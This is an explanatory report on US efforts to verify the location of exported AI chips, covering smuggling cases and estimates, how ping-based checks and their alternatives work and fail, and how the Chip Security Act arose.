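# Chip location verification in US legislation: the technology, the bills, and the resistance from industry and foreign buyers

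## What problem is chip location verification meant to solve?

Chip location verification is any method of confirming that an exported AI chip is still in the country and with the user its exporter declared. For example, an official can inspect a data centre in person, or the chip can respond to a timed signal in a remote check. Since May 2025, members of Congress have tried to make such checks compulsory, mainly through the Chip Security Act. The US government restricts who may have these chips, but smugglers get around the restrictions, and the agency in charge has little knowledge of where a chip is once a foreign buyer has it.

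An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that these chips perform enormous numbers of calculations at the same time and that only a few companies can manufacture them. The best known come from the US company Nvidia. Researchers usually count mixed hardware in "H100-equivalents", comparing each chip's operations per second with those of Nvidia's H100. The chips are normally shipped inside servers, so smuggling cases usually involve servers.

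### The export rules since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for sending the most advanced chips to China. The purpose was to keep a technological lead and limit military uses of AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The department tightened the rules in October 2023. Since then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that writes and enforces export controls, has both tightened and loosened them.

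In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Each country in the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import chips equal to roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The caps never came into force. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, a step that the BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists among the year's achievements. The caps would have limited how many chips could be diverted through any one country. Without them, enforcement depends more on knowing what happened to each shipment.

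Nvidia had meanwhile designed a chip for the Chinese market, the H20, that complied with the earlier limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of it. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 too. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

A larger loosening followed in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a stronger version of the H100, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS issued a matching rule in January 2026 for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for them. It now decides case by case, provided exporters meet conditions on security, testing and production, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's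 *BIS Export Controls*. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that the sales would ease Chinese firms' shortage of computing power for a while without altering China's drive to replace US chips. Licensed sales have been modest so far. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated in November that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since the December decision.

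An H200 in Shanghai may now be legal, so finding a chip in China is no longer enough to show that it is there illegally. Someone also has to know where that particular chip was meant to go.

### How a diversion works

Diversion, the movement of a legally exported chip to a country or user without authorisation, usually begins with an ordinary sale. US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but foreign factories make them, so US officers have little chance to stop them at a US port. The designer often does not deal with the final user either. A chip may pass from a server maker to a distributor to a reseller first, and each of those sales is an opening for smugglers, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

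*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, bases its model of smuggling mainly on two routes. In one, shell companies in third countries buy fairly small lots from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, order in bulk from server builders or chipmakers, and re-export part of what they buy. Smugglers have relabelled shipments as tea or toys. Selling the chips in China breaks no Chinese law, so sellers can advertise them openly, and CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. An inspector who later visits the original buyer may find nobody there. BIS rates a check "unverified" when its officers could not complete it, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau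 of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) lists failure to locate the buyer among the reasons.

The largest prosecution so far follows the bulk route closely. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, along with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang from its Taiwan office and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged scheme:

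1. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as though for its own use. False documents named Company-1 as the end user, which got the orders past Super Micro's internal approval.
2. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and from there to Company-1.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.
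4. The conspirators filled rented warehouse space with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, for inspectors to look at.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often wrongly give that total as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers ended up in China, but the indictment gives a specific amount only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there.

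Super Micro's auditors saw dummy servers in August 2025, and some of the same replicas were later put out for a Commerce Department inspection. Before the officer arrived, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to peel off and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, in view of surveillance cameras. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the inspection took place in December 2025 and that the indictment accuses Sun of lying to the officer during it.

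Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors unsealed the indictment, so the charges against those two remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant. The indictment gave the Chip Security Act what Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) called new urgency, and a House committee approved the bill a week later.

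### How many chips

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. When the bill first appeared, the figure in circulation was about 100,000 for 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. AI Frontiers took these numbers from a CNAS report that was not yet published. The published report raised the median to around 140,000 and gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. To produce the estimate, CNAS researchers assigned a distribution of plausible values to each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and ran a simulation that drew from those distributions many times. CNAS describes the result as an extrapolation from known cases and warns against reading it as a count.

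Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, published the fullest later estimate in April 2026. Its median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median for physical chips is about 466,000, and many of the later ones were Nvidia's B200s, which are newer and more powerful than H100s. If the median is right, smuggled hardware makes up roughly a third of the computing power inside China.

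Epoch AI estimated chip diversion in two ways. First, it added up every diversion alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for false or overstated claims and raised it to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the volume each seemed to handle, which gave a median of about 700,000.

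That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two groups' results are not independent, because the market half of the estimate borrows much of its structure from the CNAS model. The export half relies on a guess that around a quarter of diverted computing power is discovered, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also relies on very few cases. Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling, account for about nine tenths of the alleged total, and Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of the Megaspeed chips it had earlier failed to find. Without Megaspeed, the known cases would total roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents.

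China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets this gap as possible evidence of smuggling, though two countries' trade figures can disagree for other reasons. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, took a more cautious approach and counted only shipments that appeared in documents. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, or about half of one percent of Company-1's purchases. Shipment records alone therefore capture very little of the trade, whose existence CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) calls "indisputable."

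### What BIS can see

Exporters tell BIS in a licence application where a chip is supposed to go. To find out where it went, the agency relies on trade data, intelligence, tips, visits and companies reporting their own violations. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

BIS makes few such visits. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment, and these covered all kinds of controlled items, not just chips. Jeffrey Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the bureau he heads had 299 enforcement positions and 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas. He asked to raise those numbers to 669 and 65. A year earlier, he had put the number of overseas export control officers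 at 12, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The overseas staff seems to have grown, although the two counts may not cover the same jobs.

BIS also selects few shipments for verification and does not always carry out the checks it orders. In fiscal 2024 it selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or roughly one in ten thousand, though nobody would propose inspecting them all. The unfinished checks are harder to excuse. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 99 of 642 verifications for fiscal 2020 to 2024 were still open months or years later, and that no officer had ever made the visit for 23 of those. BIS management learned of this from the auditors. The audit covered only exports to China and Hong Kong, whereas the declared buyer of the servers in the Super Micro case was in Southeast Asia.

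More inspectors would help, but the hair dryer example suggests a limit to what they can do, because smugglers can copy the boxes and stickers that inspectors check. A remote check would repeatedly test the location of the chip itself, without anyone flying to Kuala Lumpur. CSET's researchers expect such checks to give investigators leads when a chip turns up outside its intended location, and to raise costs for smugglers, who would have to defeat the check.

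However, BIS may already have enough leads. Kessler testified that its officials have "more cases and leads than they can handle". To help, a location system would have to produce better leads than tips and trade data do, or come with more staff to pursue them. AI Frontiers conceded that regulators might struggle to act on the results without more staff and money.

### Renting instead of smuggling

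Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without moving them, for example by renting Nvidia servers over the internet from a cloud company in Malaysia. Grunewald describes this as generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The customer must also not be on US sanctions lists and must comply with restrictions on end use. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's figures exclude the remotely accessed chips.

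A location check would correctly pass every one of those rented chips, because each is in the data centre where its owner said it would be. Critics of the bill have emphasized this. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be serving a US company's regional customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in either case. The critics are right about this limit, but it does not weaken the case for using location checks to catch physical smuggling.

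Still, the two channels are probably connected. If checks made smuggling riskier, some buyers would presumably rent instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds it illogical to restrict chip sales while leaving the chips' computing power open to remote customers, and supports a separate bill that would let BIS regulate cloud rental. Rules made under that authority would require cloud companies to verify that their buyers and end users are unrestricted or hold a licence, and BIS could penalise companies in the United States or abroad that did not comply.

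## How does a ping-based location check work, and where does it fail?

A ping-based location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the response time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Researchers had already used this principle to check where cloud companies store their customers' data. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applied it to export controls.

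### One round of the check

The check needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, and a secret key stored inside the chip. The key allows attestation, a cryptographic proof of identity. The chip signs a message with the key, anyone who has the matching public key can confirm the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge it. One round goes as follows:

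1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives and checks the signature.

The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise a smuggler could record the chip's answers, ship the chip to China and leave a laptop in the original building to replay them. The chip's signature also has to cover the challenge, so that a machine near the landmark can't answer alone. It would have to forward the challenge to the chip for signing, and the detour would add to the measured time.

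Most GPUs cannot run the whole exchange themselves. An anonymous technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, assigns the networking to the server's CPU, which relays messages but must not be able to sign them. The outline also suggests that each landmark repeat the ping about 20 times and keep only the fastest reply, because congestion can only delay replies.

By July 2025 a small team had demonstrated the method on an Nvidia H100. The team were generalist software engineers who built it in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a post by a think tank that supports the bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that they used Google Cloud servers as landmarks. Nvidia's own later tool also times replies, but uses servers that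 Nvidia runs, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The demonstration is good evidence that chips already on the market have the necessary hardware. It is harder to establish whether the method would work against an owner determined to cheat.

### What the timing proves

Let d be the distance from the landmark to the chip, t the round-trip time and v the speed of the signal. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so:

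d ≤ v × t / 2

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond (ms) of round-trip time allows at most 100 km between the server and the chip. This limit holds even if the outward and return routes differ in length, because neither can be shorter than the direct distance between the two. The chip's clock does not affect the result because the server does all the timing.

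Suppose an exporter has registered a chip in Kuala Lumpur and the nearest landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km away. A signal in fibre needs at least 3 ms for the round trip. Routers, indirect cables and signing add delay, so the reply might arrive after 9 ms. That would mean the chip is no more than 900 km from Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is roughly 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be in China.

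If the reply takes 45 ms instead, the chip could be up to 4,500 km away, a range that includes Kuala Lumpur, Shenzhen and Shanghai. It is impossible to tell from the reply whether the chip has gone to Shanghai or is where it should be, behind a congested connection.

An owner can delay a reply by holding it back or routing it indirectly, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. As long as the key is safe, a fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, while a slow one is only a reason to investigate further. IAPS proposes a cut-off time for each landmark, after which a reply no longer rules out that the chip is in a restricted country. For a landmark in Singapore, the cut-off would be about 20 ms, based on the distance to Hainan. Someone hiding a chip in China could not make it reply within the cut-off, but could add enough delay to make the possible area cover the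 whole globe. AI Frontiers points out that such a vague result could itself alert regulators to tampering.

Chips that have not been diverted will also reply slowly, because internet traffic takes indirect routes. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is around nine times as far. At 100 km per millisecond, a 356 ms reply shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that reply cannot rule out any location. A regulator who treated every slow reply as a diversion would raise many false alarms.

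Radio and laser links are faster than fibre, carrying signals at close to the full speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. A cautious regulator could use that speed in the formula, which would allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time and set a limit that no signal can exceed. This changes little in the Kuala Lumpur case, since a 9 ms reply still puts the chip within 1,350 km of Singapore.

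The choice of speed matters more in an example from IAPS, which used real ping times between a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka. The one-way time was 4.665 ms. At fibre speed, that puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, which makes a location in China implausible. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same time allows a distance of about 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai. After experiments with real ping times, IAPS suspected that the stricter test, which assumes vacuum speed, would fail to clear honest chips quite often, perhaps in more than half of cases. Putting landmarks closer to the chips would reduce the problem.

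### Using several landmarks

The reply time to each landmark defines a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Suppose a second landmark, in the Malaysian city of Penang, gets a reply from the Kuala Lumpur chip in 5 ms. The chip must then be within 500 km of Penang, which excludes Singapore, but the overlap with the 900 km circle still includes part of Sumatra and the far south of Thailand. The simplest way to show that the chip is in Malaysia would be to put a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, where a 1 ms reply would place the chip within 100 km.

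Regulators may only want to know that a chip is not in China, which takes far fewer landmarks than confirming its city. IAPS thought several dozen worldwide would be enough, with a handful for each region far from China and Russia and denser coverage in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe. AI Frontiers cites work that put the number needed for good accuracy everywhere at under five hundred.

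Advocates of the bill often quote a precision of 50 or 60 miles. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives about 50. Figures like these depend on estimating where the chip is, as well as limiting how far away it could be. In the method that the unsigned outline recommends, landmarks first ping each other to measure how delay usually relates to distance in their region. The method then uses a curve that about 95% of past measurements fit to draw a tighter circle than physics alone would justify. The outline cites research that reached a precision of about 100 km this way in Europe, using 80 landmarks.

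These estimates are more precise but less certain. The true position can lie outside the estimated circle, and an owner can shift the estimate by manipulating delays. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which added delay moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A private fibre line could also make a chip seem closer than it is, because the estimate assumes the detours and congestion of ordinary traffic. It would not beat the fibre limit in the formula, because the signal would still travel through fibre.

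The Foundation for American Innovation's claim of "near perfect country-level accuracy" is too strong. The median error is 60 miles, so half of the errors are larger, and Gdansk in Poland is only about 60 miles from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

A ping-based check is more precise and can rule out more false locations when a reference point is close to the chip. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, checked the locations of GPUs rented from cloud providers. For a GPU in Sofia, they measured reply times to 30 distant reference points. The tightest limit placed it within 3,168 km of one of them, which ruled out places such as Singapore and New York but not Reykjavik. For an Nvidia B200, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 ms, so the GPU had to be within 79 km of it. Together,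 168 probes placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and excluded all 11 false locations on the test list. An older V100 was farther from any usable probe, and its result was less precise, at 270 km.

Alpay and Alpay discarded a 169th probe in the B200 test because it reported an impossibly fast reply for its registered location, which was evidently wrong. The method relies on knowing where the landmarks are and on nobody tampering with them. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. It also warns that landmarks inside China would be the most exposed to tampering. A system that only needs to show that chips are outside China does not need landmarks there.

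### Why GPS is unsuitable

A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals and reports it, so a regulator would have to trust both the signals and the report. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and IAPS cites researchers who built a device for about $200 that can fake them. The signals also pass poorly through data centre walls. Commercial chips cannot use the encrypted military signals. The unsigned outline suggests that newer authenticated signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo satellites, could supplement ping-based checks at sites near a border if the owner agreed to install an antenna.

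### What the check reveals

In each round, whoever runs the landmark learns the chip's identity and network address, when it replied, and an upper limit on its distance from the landmark. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the check would not reveal what the customer is doing with the chip, or even exactly where it is. His first claim is true of the protocol as researchers describe it, because the chip signs a random number and never sends any of its work.

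How precisely a ping can locate a chip depends on the spacing of the landmarks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a very close landmark can locate a chip quite precisely. Records from a whole fleet of chips could also reveal more than a single ping. IAPS lists possible uses that include noticing when chips have moved and detecting large clusters, though detecting clusters would require a precision of a few kilometres.

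The same 2025 proposal, which concerns AI hardware with stronger physical protection, describes a more private version. The chip contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and times the exchange. It then issues a signed statement that it is in a permitted area, without revealing any distance. This version demands more of the chip, which needs a reliable clock and must be sure that it has reached a genuine landmark. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the operator of a private data centre could impersonate the servers a chip is trying to reach. The landmarks would therefore have to prove their identity as well.

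### Chips that do not answer

A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that the check therefore cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China after a logistics firm had repacked them, so a landmark in Southeast Asia might never have received a reply from them. An investigator's lead would have been thousands of chips that someone had bought but apparently never switched on. That would count as a lead only if a rule set a deadline after delivery for a chip's first report.

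IAPS treats chips that stop reporting as suspicious, but a chip can stop for innocent reasons, such as a fault, storage or a change of owner. Firewalls usually block incoming pings, so owners would have to allow pings from the landmarks. The unsigned outline would have owners report resales and retirements so regulators could tell a scrapped chip from a missing one.

Some data centres are deliberately kept off the internet, so pings cannot reach them. CAIS Action Fund says their operators could use on-site audits instead. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed such audits as an option alongside ping-based checks.

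### Stolen keys and GPU fingerprints

The protocol's main weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key and use it in a decoy at the declared address. The decoy would answer in the chip's place, so the timing would be correct even if the chip were elsewhere.

Experts differ on how serious the risk of key extraction is. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip, very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel (2026) argue in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the hardware. Both can be right because each chip has its own key. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to repeat a difficult extraction 10,000 times, while a government that wanted a few hundred chips might think it worth the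 effort.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical quirks instead. No two chips come out of a factory exactly alike, and a suitable program can measure the differences. In their version, the many small processors inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the program records the order in which they reach it. That order varies from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint. A random number, the seed, determines which parts of the program join the race and how long each one waits, so the same chip gives a different fingerprint for every seed. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip. A landmark would later send the chip one of those seeds, time the reply and compare it with the record.

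A test of this method used 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud service, with ten runs for each of two seeds, or 480 runs in all. Eight of the ten runs served as the recorded fingerprints, and the other two as the later check. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs identified every chip correctly.

These results are promising, but the test was small. Tee and Happel say the method needs trials on many more chips, and on chips that have been moved, restarted and run at different temperatures. They also have not ruled out that an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint.

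The running time may be the bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for a signal in fibre to travel 290,000 km and back. The landmark would have to subtract the expected running time and estimate the distance from the few milliseconds left over. A cheat who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 ms, enough to hide 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan. Tee and Happel require that nobody be able to speed the function up, but that looks difficult to prove for a program that runs for seconds.

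Alpay and Alpay developed a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. It barely changed during six hours at full load, and it told two chips apart perfectly, though they were different models. They argue that tying the fingerprint to the network timing would defeat a relay, in which a machine in a permitted place answers for a chip elsewhere. But in the B200 test, the probes timed replies from the host computer rather than the GPU, so a nearby machine could in principle answer them while a distant GPU produced the fingerprint. To prevent this, the fingerprint needs to be part of the timed reply, as the signature is in the original protocol, but so far it is too slow for that.

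### How the alternatives compare

CSET evaluated the available methods on four criteria, which are roughly as follows: verifiability (whether an outsider can confirm the result), accuracy (how closely the method locates the chip), security (how hard the result is to fake) and repeatability (how often it is practical to repeat the check). It concluded that ping-based checks and physical inspections were the most feasible. It ranked pings above other forms of geolocation, inventory software, mail-in checks and video inspections, and recommended sending inspectors to follow up the leads that pings produce. It also warned that the shortcomings of location verification had received too little attention.

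The table applies the four criteria to each method, relying mainly on Avellar and Grunewald's descriptions of how the methods work.

| Method | Verifiability | Accuracy | Security | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based check | Signature and timing, measured from outside | Under 100 km to thousands of km, depending on the landmarks | Good while the key is safe | Many times a day, if the chip is online |
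| On-site inspection | Inspector sees the hardware | The exact building | Open to replicas and false labels | Rare, because of cost |
| Video inspection | Auditor sees what the camera shows | The building, if the video is genuine | Open to staging and synthetic video | Cheaper than a visit |
| Mail-in check | Inspector holds the chip | Within shipping range of the drop-off point | Open to swapped serial numbers | Small samples |
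| Inventory software | Depends on the owner's records | Whatever the owner enters | Weak against a dishonest owner | Continuous |
| Neighbouring chips | Chips confirm one another | Shows only that they are together | Fails if the whole group moves | Continuous |

In a mail-in check, BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, on par with pings and on-site visits, and think better of it than CSET does. Its strength is that a small random sample can reveal large-scale diversion. If a company has diverted half of its chips, a request for five has a 97% chance of including at least one diverted chip, though the chance falls to 41% if it has diverted a tenth.

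The mail-in check's weak point is its deadline. A flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes about six hours, so a well-organised smuggler could perhaps bring a chip back in time to mail it. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier. This would make it riskier to post the chip from the wrong country, but a smuggler could still carry it back first. They think the burden on honest owners would be small, since data centres already replace failed chips. In one group of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

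Video is cheaper than a visit, but the owner controls what the auditor sees. An auditor can rule out a prerecorded video by directing the person holding the camera, choosing racks without warning or asking that person to hold up a code. Fixed cameras could carry their own cryptographic keys and monitor one another for tampering, an idea borrowed from the monitoring of nuclear sites. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video check as only medium in effectiveness, partly because software can now generate convincing fake video in real time.

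Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of the company Caspia Technologies, described the neighbour method to Semiconductor Engineering. Systems in a data centre regularly ping those around them and detect when one disappears. The method is less intrusive than the others because nobody outside needs to know where the systems are. It would work well against an employee who secretly sells a few servers, but would do little against a front company that sends an entire order to China, because the chips could keep pinging one another there. A landmark that located even one of the group would largely fix this weakness.

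Attestation could also help inspectors detect dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers only for a first screening, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its key, which an empty server case cannot do, whatever its label.

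## How did the idea get from research papers into bills in Congress?

Location checks for AI chips were first proposed by researchers in compute governance, a small field that studies how governments could oversee AI through the hardware it runs on. The researchers were concerned about smuggling, but several of their papers also discussed the possibility that rival countries might one day use such checks to verify an agreement on AI. The legislators who took up the idea in spring 2025 mainly wanted to keep American chips out of China.

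### The research papers, 2023 to early 2025

These researchers focused on hardware because it is easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but a chip is a physical object, and a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, design and make the best ones. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules could target them with little effect on the rest of the electronics industry.

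In early 2023 Yonadav Shavit and Mauricio Baker each suggested a central registry of AI chips, and IAPS credits them with the idea. Baker's paper drew lessons for AI treaties from nuclear arms control. That October, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald focused on smuggling in a paper for CNAS. They estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. In 2025 CNAS raised its estimate of the number of chips more than tenfold.

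CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) combined the two lines of work. It proposed "on-chip governance", secure mechanisms inside chips that could help apply policy directly to the hardware, and identified export enforcement as the promising early use. Later, the same mechanisms might let an AI developer prove facts about a training run, such as how much computation it took, to the other parties to an international agreement. CNAS warned that existing chips' security features could not yet withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to fix this.

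CNAS wanted the White House to set up a working group, led by the government's standards institute, to get these mechanisms into every export-controlled data-centre chip. It also suggested that the Commerce Department promise export-market access to chip companies that developed the mechanisms, for example by relaxing its near-automatic refusals for lower-risk customers in China. CNAS took a recent request for comment from the department as a sign of official interest.

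The 2024 IAPS paper focused on location, which it divided into two problems. IAPS thought the harder one, finding any chip anywhere, still needed research. For the easier one, confirming that a chip was not in a restricted country, it considered a solution "probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible." It addressed that advice to chip designers, who could start with the chips most at risk of diversion.

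Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, including Fist, listed verification of chip location as an unsolved problem in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), and cautioned that hardware monitoring could also be used to spy on people using chips legitimately. In December 2024, Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri returned to export controls in CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*. They presented hardware mechanisms as a way to enforce rules that shell companies could evade and that risked becoming too burdensome for honest exporters.

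The idea gained prominent backers in March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They wanted the great powers to deter one another from a reckless race to superintelligence and to cooperate in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. To keep it from terrorists, they proposed that governments treat advanced chips much like the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and using security features such as geolocation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliated advocacy group, urged policymakers to put the strategy into action.

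### DeepSeek and the bills of May 2025

Meanwhile the Chinese company DeepSeek had released AI models that rivalled American ones, apparently with the help of American chips. On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published its investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee found that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. This does not show that the chips were smuggled, because some restricted chips had been legal to sell when China bought them. The H20, for example, had needed an export licence only since that month.

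The committee's two main recommendations were to strengthen export controls, including their enforcement, and to prepare for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI. According to The National CIO Review's *U.S. House Links DeepSeek to Chinese Military and Tech Misuse*, the committee also called in its report for monitoring how buyers used advanced chips after sale.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who had designed chips, made a more specific proposal. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025), he described plans for a bill that would require the Commerce Department to write rules on tracking exported chips and on preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. He said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, also supported the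 concept and was about to meet members of both chambers to discuss legislation.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (S. 1705) on 8 May. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House companion (H.R. 3447) with Foster as co-lead. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) lists eight sponsors, four from each party, including Moolenaar; Raja Krishnamoorthi, the China committee's senior Democrat; and Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. The House bill required location verification but left out Foster's start-up restriction.

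The timing also mattered. The Trump administration had just dropped the Biden rule that would have capped chip exports to many countries, and that week the president was in the Middle East announcing deals to sell chips there. More chips were about to go to places where smugglers could forward them on.

The public evidence of how the idea reached these legislators is thin, and it does not establish who gave it to them or who drafted the legislation. According to Huizenga's announcement, as printed by Big Rapids Daily News, the DeepSeek report had highlighted the issue. Foster told Reuters he had "enough input" to begin detailed talks with chip companies, but did not say whose. In the same article Fist, by then at the Institute for Progress as well as CNAS, explained how tracking would help BIS decide which chips to investigate. IAPS's *Compute Policy* describes Burga's work with those two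 organisations as "translating compute policy proposals". The researchers were therefore trying to reach policymakers, and reporters covering the bill were calling them.

### What the May 2025 text required

The House text, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, gives most of the work to the Commerce Department, on this schedule:

| Time after enactment | What Commerce would do |
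|---|---|
| Within 180 days | Require location verification on covered chips, and require licence holders to report diversion and tampering |
| Within 1 year | Assess further security mechanisms and report to Congress |
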